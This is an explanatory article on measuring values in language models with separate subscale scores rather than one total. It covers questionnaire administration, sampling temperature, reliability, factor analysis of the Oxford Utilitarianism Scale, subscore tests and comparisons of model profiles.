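# Measuring separate value dimensions in language models instead of one total score

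## What is being measured when a language model answers a values questionnaire?

A values questionnaire is a set of statements or questions that researchers use to estimate what a respondent considers important, right or worth pursuing. Psychologists have given such questionnaires to people for decades, and more recently they and computer scientists have begun giving them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their answers are harder to interpret than to collect, because psychologists wrote most of the questions for people, and researchers still dispute whether a model's scores reflect values at all.

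Giving values questionnaires to language models is a form of psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review with 412 references, covers personality, values, morality and political attitudes as well as reasoning, social understanding and language. Psychologists call an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness, a construct. When Ye and colleagues apply the word to models, they mean only a systematic pattern in the responses and make no claim about an inner state behind it. For values and cultural orientation alone, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) counts fourteen instruments that researchers have proposed for models. Five consist of new items written to fit a theory, five are human questionnaires given to models directly, and four draw on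 existing test batteries, survey waves or collections of items.

One reason for this activity is that companies and governments want to compare models before they rely on them. Didenko and colleagues point to hiring and customer service, where a model can be fluent in a language and still give advice that fits another society's norms. Questionnaires also give developers an easy way to check the effects of training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and act on values they have chosen, and they can compare its answers from before and after this step to see whether they changed as intended.

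Social scientists also use models as stand-ins for human respondents. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses models to simulate psychology experiments on whole populations, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses personality questionnaires to test how well models can imitate respondents. Social scientists want the model's answers to match those of the people it imitates, whereas a developer checking the model's training cares about its default answers.

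### Items, subscales and profiles

Suppose a researcher wants to measure attitudes to environmental protection. She writes four statements, and respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows one respondent's answers to this invented questionnaire.

| Item | Dimension | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would pay more for electricity if it saved a forest. | Personal sacrifice | 5 | 5 |
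| 2. I would not give up flying to reduce pollution. | Personal sacrifice | 1 | 5 |
| 3. The state should fine households that do not sort their waste. | Support for compulsion | 2 | 2 |
| 4. The state should forbid building on wetlands, even where people need houses. | Support for compulsion | 1 | 1 |

Each statement is an item, and the numbers from 1 to 5 form the rating scale. Item 2 is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement with it indicates less of the attitude, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 6. The other three items are forward-keyed, so their answers stay unchanged. Personal sacrifice and support for compulsion are two value dimensions, components of the broader attitude that each get their own score. The items that measure one dimension form a subscale. This respondent's mean is 5 on the first subscale and 1.5 on the second, and these two separate scores are the respondent's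 profile. The total score is the average of all four items, 3.25.

An attitude is an evaluation of something specific, here environmental protection, while a value is more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates this research, describes values as desirable goals that apply across actions and situations and that each person ranks by importance. Most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so Schwartz (2022) holds that how people act depends on the relative importance of the values involved. Two people may care equally about nature and still disagree about item 4 because one gives more weight to the families who need houses.

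### Two theories of what people value

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the goal behind each: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism extends that concern to all people and to nature. He arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism and benevolence, because pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from samples in 67 nations, where people differed greatly in which values they put first but much less in which they experienced as conflicting. The arrangement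 also implies that if voting for a left-wing party correlates most with universalism and least with security, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily along both sides of the circle from universalism to security. The theory dates from 1992, and hundreds of studies had used it by 2012 (Schwartz, 2012).

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed moral foundations theory, building on the work of the anthropologist Richard Shweder. They argue that moral judgements rest on several innate foundations, each paired with its own kind of violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. They later added liberty and oppression. Two people can condemn the same act on different grounds. One may object to a soldier's desertion because it endangers his comrades, and the other because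 it is disloyal, even if nobody is harmed. Researchers measure the foundations mainly with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being."

Scores from different theories of values cannot be converted into one another. For example, Didenko and colleagues note that self-direction in Schwartz's theory has no counterpart on the sacred-to-secular axis that other researchers use to compare cultures. Anyone who claims that one model is more "traditional" than another therefore has to name the theory behind the claim.

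### Giving the questionnaire to a model

Researchers usually measure the values in Schwartz's theory with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its common version has 40 short descriptions of fictional people, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. To give it to a model, a researcher writes a prompt, the text the model receives as input, which contains the item, the answer options and an instruction. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) collects instructions modelled on those of earlier studies. One tells the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation and must reply with only a rating, and adds "Don't overthink it." The questions also vary, with some asking how far a statement applies to the model and others how far the model agrees with it. Chat models can answer such questions directly, but a base model, which has had only the first phase of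 training and just continues text, needs a different format. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which has models rate how they would feel in various situations, gives its base model sentences that break off just before the rating.

The researcher must next decide whether to present each item in a fresh conversation or all the items in one. In fresh conversations, no earlier answer can influence a later one, because a model carries nothing over between conversations unless someone puts it in the prompt. This takes a separate call to the model for every item, so giving a 300-item personality inventory five times takes 1,500 calls. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* skips repeated runs of its most demanding 300-item configurations for that reason. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input. *The psychophysics of affect in large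 language models* includes this as a test condition by pasting all previous questions and answers above each new one.

Then there is chance. At each step the model's computation gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and a sampling program picks one. Suppose that for item 1 the probabilities are 60% for "4", 30% for "5" and 10% for "3". Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these odds. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

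$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0 the program takes the most probable token. A researcher using temperature 0 would record a 4 for this item, while one who sampled many times at temperature 1 would record an average near 4.2.

Studies use different sampling temperatures. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives the Portrait Values Questionnaire at temperature 0, whereas *Teaching Values to Machines* uses 0.7 and repeats each prompt 100 times. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* aimed for 0.5, but two of OpenAI's reasoning models, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2, accept only 1.0. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same output twice. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature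 0 and got 80 different completions because of how servers process requests in batches.

Repeated runs average out the randomness in sampling but not the effect of a particular wording, which is the same in every run. Didenko and colleagues report an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365. Varying the prompt addresses the effect of wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* averages its results over five versions of each prompt, produced by having five different models rewrite the original.

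Finally, the researcher has to turn text into a number. A short program can read "4", but it needs a rule for answers such as "4, though it depends on the forest". If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can ignore the text and compare the probabilities of the five digits, as some studies in Ye and colleagues' review do. Companies that sell online access to their models rarely disclose these probabilities. A model may also refuse to answer, typically with a statement that an AI has no personal views. The researcher can then repeat the call, make the instruction firmer or leave the item blank. Blanks matter when they cluster in one dimension. For example, if a model refuses item 4 and answers the rest, its score for support for compulsion depends entirely on its answer about waste fines.

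Researchers usually treat the default model, with no instruction to play a role, as one respondent. A hundred runs then count as one respondent answering a hundred times rather than as a sample of a hundred people. Researchers can instead treat the model as a population by having it answer as a retired nurse, then as a young farmer, and so on, and analysing the answers as if they came from different people. Ye and colleagues argue that the first approach measures a model's own tendencies and the second its capacity to imitate, and that researchers should state which they want to measure. They also describe an intermediate approach, in which the wording varies but the model plays no role.

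Even a carefully obtained score is hard to interpret on its own. A psychologist can report that a person scores higher than 90% of a reference group. Ye and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the reference group should be for models. The field also has no agreed temperature or prompt, so scores from two studies are often not comparable.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a score across items, wordings or repeated runs. If a model rates item 1 at 5 in the morning and at 2 in the afternoon, a single reading of that item is worth little. For consistency across items, the most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

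$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $s_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $s_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' summed scores. Two items with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.6 have a summed variance of 3.2, which gives an alpha of 0.75. If the items were uncorrelated, alpha would be 0. Computing alpha requires respondents who differ from one another, so a researcher who counts the default model as one respondent needs many models, or one model under many different prompts.

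Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that outputs "4" for every item is perfectly consistent, but its answers provide no information about its values.

Some of the evidence comes from how answers within the questionnaire correlate. If personal sacrifice and support for compulsion are separate dimensions, answers to items 1 and 2 should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to items 3 and 4. Researchers usually check this structure with factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining the correlations among items with a smaller number of unobserved dimensions.

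Other evidence comes from comparing the questionnaire with other measures. People who score high on the environmental questionnaire should also score high on an established measure of concern for nature. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. Schwartz gives a looser example from a European survey with more than 35,000 respondents. People who put more weight on conformity and tradition were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, and people who put more weight on universalism were more likely to agree, as the meanings of those values would suggest. A measure should also be distinct from measures of other things, which is called discriminant validity. If the environmental score almost perfectly tracked respondents' general wish to look good, it would be measuring that wish instead. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies both tests to answers from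 GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

The last kind of evidence is whether scores predict behaviour. People who score high on personal sacrifice, for example, should fly less than people who score low. Models don't fly, so researchers look at what they do for users. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) pairs the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with requests for advice such as "Should I report my colleague's underperformance to my manager?" If the questionnaire measures something that guides a model's behaviour, a model that scores high on loyalty should answer that request differently from one that scores low.

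## How do survey researchers divide one attitude into several dimensions?

Survey researchers often suspect that an attitude has several dimensions before they know what they are. To identify them, they define the attitude, write many items and collect answers. They then look for groups of items whose answers correlate, check whether the same groups appear with new respondents, and test whether the resulting subscales relate differently to other measures.

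The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, for example, measures support for utilitarianism on two dimensions. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. For years psychologists measured people's leaning towards it with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Several studies found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to push, which would be surprising if pushing showed equal concern for everyone. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that utilitarianism has two components and that the dilemmas captured only the first. A person can accept either component without the other. The first, instrumental harm, is willingness to harm some people in order to help more. The second,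 impartial beneficence, is giving everyone's well-being equal weight, even at great cost to oneself.

### Defining the attitude and writing items

Kahane and colleagues put the classical theory at the top of their scale and placed ordinary people nearer to or further from it. They did not just ask people whether they agreed with the theory, because many who like it in the abstract reject what it implies, such as killing one patient to give his organs to five others.

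The researchers gathered more than 200 items from earlier studies, but most were variants of trolley dilemmas. Factor analysis can find only the dimensions that the items cover, so a pool of trolley dilemmas could not have yielded a beneficence factor. The researchers therefore also searched philosophical works for points where utilitarianism conflicts with everyday morality, and cut the combined pool to 94 items. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of the theory, rated how well each item separated utilitarian from non-utilitarian views. The researchers then reworded some items and dropped others, which left 77.

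### The factor model

They then recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After excluding those who answered twice or failed attention checks, they had ratings of all 77 items from 960 people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Factor analysis treats each answer as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus an error:

$$x_i = \sum_k \lambda_{ik} F_k + e_i$$

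Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$, $F_k$ is the respondent's position on factor $k$, and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to the item, including chance. The loading $\lambda_{ik}$ expresses how strongly the item depends on the factor. When items and factors are all on a standard scale with a variance of 1, and each item loads on one factor only, the model implies a simple formula for the correlation between two items:

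$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j \phi$$

The last term, $\phi$, is the correlation between the two items' factors, and equals 1 if they share a factor.

Six items from the finished scale show the pattern. Three concern beneficence: a duty to donate a kidney (loading 0.78), to sacrifice a leg to save a life (0.71) and to give away money one doesn't need (0.56). Three concern harm: accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage (0.79), harming one innocent person to help several (0.72) and torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb (0.68). The loadings are those of Kahane and colleagues' 960 respondents. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between the factors, the formula gives these correlations:

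| | Kidney | Leg | Money | Collateral | Harm one | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Leg | 0.55 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Money | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Collateral | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Harm one | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Torture | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1 |

The two clusters are the blocks at the top left and bottom right of the table. A single factor could not produce these correlations. All four items would need loadings of about 0.75 on that factor to give correlations of 0.55 between kidney and leg and 0.57 between collateral and harm one. Kidney and collateral would then correlate at about 0.56, but their correlation in the table is 0.03.

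Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations between items. When there are two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings reproduce those correlations equally well. Researchers choose among them by rotation, which usually means looking for the set in which each item depends mainly on one factor. Kahane and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which allows the factors to correlate.

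### Choosing the number of factors

This first stage is exploratory factor analysis, in which the researcher does not specify beforehand which items belong together. The researcher still has to choose the number of factors. A common guide is the eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance a factor accounts for, in units of one item's variance. The table above has two eigenvalues of about 2 and four below 0.7, so keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 correctly gives two factors.

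With many items, the same rule keeps too many factors. It kept 19 for the 77 items, which together explained 57% of the variance. A scree plot suggested six. This plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the point where the curve flattens. Many statisticians prefer parallel analysis, which keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than random data of the same size would produce.

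Kahane and colleagues removed 13 items that did not load at 0.30 or more on any factor, reran the analysis, removed five more, and repeated this process until the tenth analysis, which left 35 items on four factors. Together, the factors explained 43% of the variance. They were beneficence, harm, rejection of traditional rules (such as those about sex and punishment), and honesty and promises. The researchers named each factor by reading its items and judging what they had in common.

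### Confirming the structure

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which item loads on which factor and measures how far the correlations implied by that model depart from the observed ones. Kahane and colleagues relied mainly on three measures of fit. The standardised root-mean-square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed and an implied correlation, and they required 0.08 or less. The comparative fit index (CFI) expresses how much better the model fits than one in which no items correlate at all, and they required at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit for each degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size:

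$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures the total misfit, $N$ is the number of respondents and $df$ is the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the model estimates. The limit was 0.07.

The researchers used these measures both to test the scale and to shorten it. They cut the beneficence items from eleven to five and the harm items from nine to four. They based some decisions on statistics and others on theory. One item they dropped compared killing a severely disabled person with killing a chimpanzee, partly because it mixed harm with impartiality. They discarded the honesty factor because it fitted poorly and because few people of any moral outlook think that lying is always wrong. They also left out the factor for traditional rules, since many people who reject such rules are not utilitarians.

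The final two-factor model of nine items met every fit criterion, with a CFI of 0.967, an RMSEA of 0.049 and an SRMR of 0.040. A single-factor model fit very poorly, with a CFI of 0.287, but it covered 15 items, including six about traditional rules, so it did not test whether one factor could account for the final nine. One factor is still implausible, because the two subscales had a correlation of only 0.04.

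The analyses so far all used the same 960 people. A structure chosen on one sample partly reflects chance patterns in that sample, so the more important test used 282 new respondents. The two-factor model again met the criteria (CFI 0.975, RMSEA 0.043, SRMR 0.048), and the subscales correlated at 0.14.

### Testing whether the subscales behave differently

Items can split into two groups for reasons unrelated to the attitude being measured, such as phrasing, so researchers check whether the subscales relate differently to measures outside the questionnaire. Kahane and colleagues gave the 282 respondents a standard measure of empathic concern, which covers sympathy for people in trouble. Empathic concern correlated at 0.33 with the beneficence subscale and at −0.16 with the harm subscale.

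The opposite signs suggest that the two subscales measure different qualities. If both were imperfect measures of one quality, their correlations with empathic concern would have the same sign, because measurement error can weaken a correlation but cannot systematically reverse it. The signs also make psychological sense, since someone who feels strongly for other people has reason both to help distant strangers and to recoil from torturing an innocent person.

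Other measures separated the subscales similarly. Psychopathic traits correlated at 0.30 with harm but did not correlate significantly with beneficence, which explains the puzzle about the trolley dilemmas. Respondents said how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. The amount correlated at 0.40 with beneficence and at 0.03 with harm.

The separation is not complete. People who scored high on beneficence were also somewhat more willing to approve of the killing in trolley-style dilemmas, and the difference between the two subscales on this measure was not statistically significant. The researchers found this puzzling, because in their earlier work willingness to sacrifice had not gone with impartial concern. Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism correlated at 0.37 with beneficence and much more weakly with harm. (The paper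 elsewhere gives 0.81 and 0.70 for these relations, but its own table shows that those are the subscales' correlations with the total score, to which both contribute.)

Experiments can also show whether something that changes one score leaves the other unchanged. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, told some people to rely on emotion when answering the scale and others to rely on reason. In the first of three studies, with 263 participants, the mean score for instrumental harm was 3.54 in the emotion group and 4.27 in the reason group. The means for impartial beneficence, 4.14 and 4.02, did not differ significantly. The two later studies used revised instructions, and the three together supported the same conclusion. Everett and Earp helped build the scale, so this is not an independent test.

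### Correlated but distinct: two kinds of sexism

Related dimensions can still deserve separate scores. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory in 1996 to measure two attitudes they expected to occur together. Hostile sexism is resentment of women who supposedly seek power over men. Benevolent sexism is the belief that women are purer and more delicate than men, and that men should cherish and protect them. In Glick and Fiske's theory, both arise because men have more power than women but depend on them for intimacy and family life. Women who challenge this arrangement are punished with hostility, while those who accept it are rewarded with benevolence.

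The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has eleven items each for hostile and benevolent sexism. People who score high on one subscale tend to score high on the other, and Glick, Fiske and colleagues found the same tendency across 19 countries in a survey of some 15,000 people, published in 2000. But hostile sexism goes with negative stereotypes of women, and benevolent sexism with positive ones, when researchers hold the other kind constant.

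Researchers hold a variable constant by computing a partial correlation. For a view of women $v$, benevolent sexism $b$ and hostile sexism $h$, it is

$$r_{vb \cdot h} = \frac{r_{vb} - r_{vh}\,r_{bh}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{vh}^2)(1-r_{bh}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a favourable view of women correlates at 0.25 with benevolent sexism and at −0.10 with hostile sexism, and that the two subscales correlate at 0.45. The partial correlations, each controlling for the other subscale, are 0.33 and −0.25. Both are stronger than the raw correlations because people who score high on one kind of sexism often score high on the other, so the opposite associations partly offset each other in the raw figures.

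### When a total is justified

A total score makes sense when the items mostly measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha does not establish this. For example, six items might form two groups of three, with each item loading at 0.3 on a general factor shared by all six and at 0.7 on a factor specific to its group. Alpha for the total is 0.71, which many researchers would accept, although the general factor accounts for little of the variance in the total score.

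Hierarchical omega measures that contribution directly. The researcher fits a model in which every item loads on one general factor and on one group factor, with all the factors uncorrelated, and computes

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_{ig}\right)^2}{\sigma_T^2}$$

where $\lambda_{ig}$ is item $i$'s loading on the general factor and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total. In the example the general loadings sum to 1.8, whose square is 3.24. The total has a variance of 14.58, so omega is 0.22. With the loadings swapped, 0.7 on the general factor and 0.3 on the group factors, it is 0.81, and the total is mostly a measure of one thing. Proposed minimum values range from about 0.5 to 0.8.

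With only two subscales, the data cannot determine the general factor without an extra assumption. If it contributes equally to both subscale sums on the Oxford scale, omega calculated from the figures for Kahane and colleagues' 282 respondents is about 0.24.

A total can also be the better choice when the subscales are too unreliable to add information. The statistician Shelby Haberman published a test for this in 2008, with examinations in mind, where schools and candidates often want separate marks for parts of a short paper. A person's true score on a subscale is the average they would get over endlessly many equivalent versions of it. Haberman's test compares how well the observed subscale score and the observed total predict that true score. For the subscale, the proportion of variance predicted is its reliability, $\rho_S$. For the total it is

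$$R_T = \frac{(\rho_S\sigma_S^2 + c)^2}{\rho_S\,\sigma_S^2\,\sigma_T^2}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the subscale and $c$ its covariance with the rest of the items. The subscale is worth reporting if $\rho_S$ is larger than $R_T$.

If two subscales have equal variances, reliabilities of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.55, the total score predicts 71% of the variance in each subscale's true score, while the subscale's own score predicts only 60%. The total predicts better because it includes the respondent's answers on the other subscale, which also carry information about that true score. A subscale can do worse than the total just because it is short, in which case adding items may help.

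The Oxford scale passes this test easily. Capraro and colleagues' first study gives reliabilities of 0.78 for beneficence and 0.73 for harm, the lower of two values for that subscale. Combining these with the variances and correlation from the 282 respondents gives figures of only 0.54 and 0.39 for the total. Kahane and colleagues defend keeping both subscales in one instrument because utilitarian theory unites them, but they recommend prioritizing the separate scores. They repeat this advice in a post for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the scoring instructions in *OUS English Original* call for a mean on each subscale.

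### Disputes over how many dimensions there are

Researchers who agree that one total score is too few can still disagree about how many dimensions to measure. Glick and Fiske split benevolent sexism into three parts: protectiveness, the belief that women and men have complementary qualities, and the belief that a man needs a woman's love to be complete. They did not find separate parts in hostile sexism, so their inventory can yield two scores or four, depending on how much detail a researcher needs. Schwartz later divided his circle of ten values into 19 narrower ones, which he could do because he regards the circle as a continuum.

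The beneficence subscale could also be divided. Three of its five items are about self-sacrifice, one is about treating strangers like friends and family, and one is about whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm. Kahane and colleagues acknowledge that self-sacrifice and impartiality may be distinct. The item on treating strangers equally is the most direct statement of impartiality, but it had the lowest loading of the five in both samples (0.44 and 0.38). If the item pool had included more items like it, the analysis might have produced another factor.

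How strongly the dimensions correlate can also depend on who answers. Kahane and colleagues gave the nine items to 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy, and the two subscales correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.14 among lay people. The philosophers' ratings of how utilitarian they were correlated slightly more with the total (0.76) than with either subscale (0.73 and 0.69), so for them a total score loses little information. Training in philosophy may teach people to connect the two ideas, or the subject may attract people who already do, but the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

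Translations of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale have given mixed results. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which reports on a Spanish version, found the two dimensions among 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, found that two factors fitted the answers of 378 Germans well. They made a new translation because an earlier German one had not shown a stable structure in a much larger project, which Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues describe in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*. Ambrasė and colleagues note that most versions, but not all, have two factors, and that the relations with empathy were reversed in the Turkish validation. Poor translation and real cultural difference could each produce such results, and factor analysis alone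 cannot show which is responsible.

The statistical case for subscores shifts considerably in a Chinese version of the scale. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports an alpha of 0.89 for all nine items, 0.79 for beneficence and 0.86 for harm. If the nine items vary about equally, these values imply a correlation of roughly 0.74 between the subscales. The total would then predict true beneficence better than the beneficence subscale does (0.85 against 0.79), while the total and the harm subscale would predict true harm almost equally well. Hierarchical omega, under the same assumption as before, would be about 0.85. These results do not prove that the respondents have a single utilitarian attitude, because agreeing with any of the nine items raises the score, so a habit of agreeing with statements would also increase the correlation between the subscales.

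## What does a single score hide?

A total score is an average, so a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, if $B$ is a respondent's mean on the five beneficence items and $H$ the mean on the four harm items, the average of all nine is

$$T = \frac{5B + 4H}{9}$$

A respondent who scores 4.0 on both subscales has a total of 4.0. So does one who scores 4.8 for beneficence and 3.0 for harm, or 5.6 and 2.0. On a graph of beneficence against harm, all the profiles with this total lie on a straight line. At one end is (6.4, 1.0), the profile of someone who would make great sacrifices for strangers and flatly rejects harming anyone for the greater good. At the other is (1.6, 7.0), the profile of someone who feels little duty to help but would approve of killing innocent people whenever that saves more lives. With three dimensions,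 the profiles that share a total lie on a plane, and each further dimension adds another way for a profile to change without affecting the total.

The weights of five and four come from the number of items in each subscale. Those numbers depend on which items Kahane and colleagues kept when they shortened the scale, not on a judgement that beneficence matters a quarter more than harm.

### Fifteen models on the utilitarianism scale

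*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the nine items to 15 chat models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The scale's original instructions label only three of the seven points, so the researchers wrote six versions that list every option. Half begin with "strongly disagree" and half with "strongly agree". Two versions use only words. The other four number the options, and 7 means strong agreement in two of them and strong disagreement in the other two. Averaging over the versions offsets a tendency to choose a particular number or position in the list, but not a tendency to agree with statements, which could also explain the scores.

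At a temperature of 0.5, each model answered every item ten times under each version, which makes 540 answers. It had to copy the statement and reason about it in writing before answering. GPT-3.5 then converted the text into a number or recorded a refusal.

Fifteen models and two subscales give 30 measurements, and Marraffini and colleagues judged 25 of them consistent enough to interpret. They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram of the variances. The five measurements they discarded have standard deviations between 2.28 and 2.76, compared with at most 1.85 for those they kept. Four of the five are harm scores. Llama 3 8B, for example, had a usable beneficence score but an unusable harm score, and a total would have combined them. However, the standard deviation is only a rough guide to consistency because it is calculated across all the items in a subscale, so a model that always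 accepts collateral damage and always rejects torture would also have a large standard deviation.

The researchers compared the models with Kahane and colleagues' 282 lay respondents, who had averaged 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. Of the 14 usable beneficence scores, ten were significantly higher than the lay mean and two were significantly lower. Of the 11 usable harm scores, nine were significantly lower and one was significantly higher. Most models endorsed helping strangers more strongly than the lay respondents did, and less strongly endorsed harming some people to help others. This combination did not match the scores of philosophers from any moral school in the comparison. Larger models tended to score lower on beneficence, which brought them closer to the lay respondents.

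Because the original scale has only nine items, Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 110 more in the same style. Three experts in utilitarianism rated these, and 90 remained after corrections and filtering. Nine of the models also answered the new items. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than one point between the new mean and the original one. The exception was a harm score that the researchers had already discarded as inconsistent. One point is a wide margin on this scale, since some models differ from lay people by less than that. No human sample has answered the 90 new items, so the comparison with people uses only the original nine.

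Newer models have replaced all 15, whose scores serve here only as arithmetic examples. Marraffini and colleagues report the subscales separately. The last two columns of the table combine the subscale means, the first weighting each item equally and the second weighting each subscale equally.

| Respondent | Beneficence | Harm | Average of nine items | Average of two subscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
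| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| ChatGPT-0613 | 4.78 | 3.03 | 4.00 | 3.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 | 3.40 | 3.28 |
| Lay respondents | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 | 3.13 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.05 |

Gemini Pro 1.0 and ChatGPT-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, are almost equally utilitarian by their average score on nine items, but Gemini scores about a point higher on beneficence and 1.4 points lower on harm. Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.78 points higher than lay respondents on beneficence and 1.19 lower on harm, but these differences almost cancel, so its total is close to theirs. Whether Llama 3 70B or Claude 3 Opus has the higher total depends on whether the items or the subscales have equal weight.

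Two models can also have equal totals only at certain settings. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature 0, Gemini's total was 4.36 and ChatGPT's was 3.77. The contrast between their profiles was more stable, with Gemini still scoring higher on beneficence (5.97 against 4.53) and lower on harm (2.34 against 2.83).

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with groups of two or three copies of the same model that discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds. In groups, all six models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable, although for GPT-4.1 the rise was significant only in groups of three. The researchers then used the utilitarianism scale and other tests to look for the cause, and found that some models had become more impartial between strangers and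 people close to them, while others had given less weight to moral rules. Human groups show a similar rise, but an earlier study traced it to greater concern for consequences. The acceptability ratings alone would not reveal these differences.

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat the nine items as a measure of one value. They instruct 12 models, including GPT-5.2, to endorse or reject utilitarianism, then test whether the models' political answers change. The scale is one of two instruments they use to give that instruction. A model that agrees with all nine items moves up on both dimensions, so any political shift that follows could come from either.

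### Level, spread and shape

One alternative to comparing totals is to separate a profile's level, spread and shape, as the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser proposed in 1953. Level is the average of the profile's scores. Spread is how far the scores lie from that average. Shape is the pattern that remains after removing level and spread. It shows which dimensions are above or below the average, and by how much relative to one another.

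Take three invented profiles on three dimensions: (6, 4, 2), (5, 4, 3) and (2, 4, 6). All have a level of 4, so an unweighted total would treat them as equal. The profiles (6, 4, 2) and (5, 4, 3) have the same shape but different spreads, while (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6) have the same spread but opposite shapes. For two profiles $x$ and $y$, the average squared difference between their scores splits exactly into these parts:

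$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2 = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - r)$$

Here $K$ is the number of dimensions, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the levels, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the scores within each profile, and $r$ is the correlation between the profiles. The three terms on the right are the differences in level, spread and shape, in that order. For (6, 4, 2) and (5, 4, 3), the whole difference of 0.67 is in spread. For (6, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 6), the difference is 10.67, all in shape.

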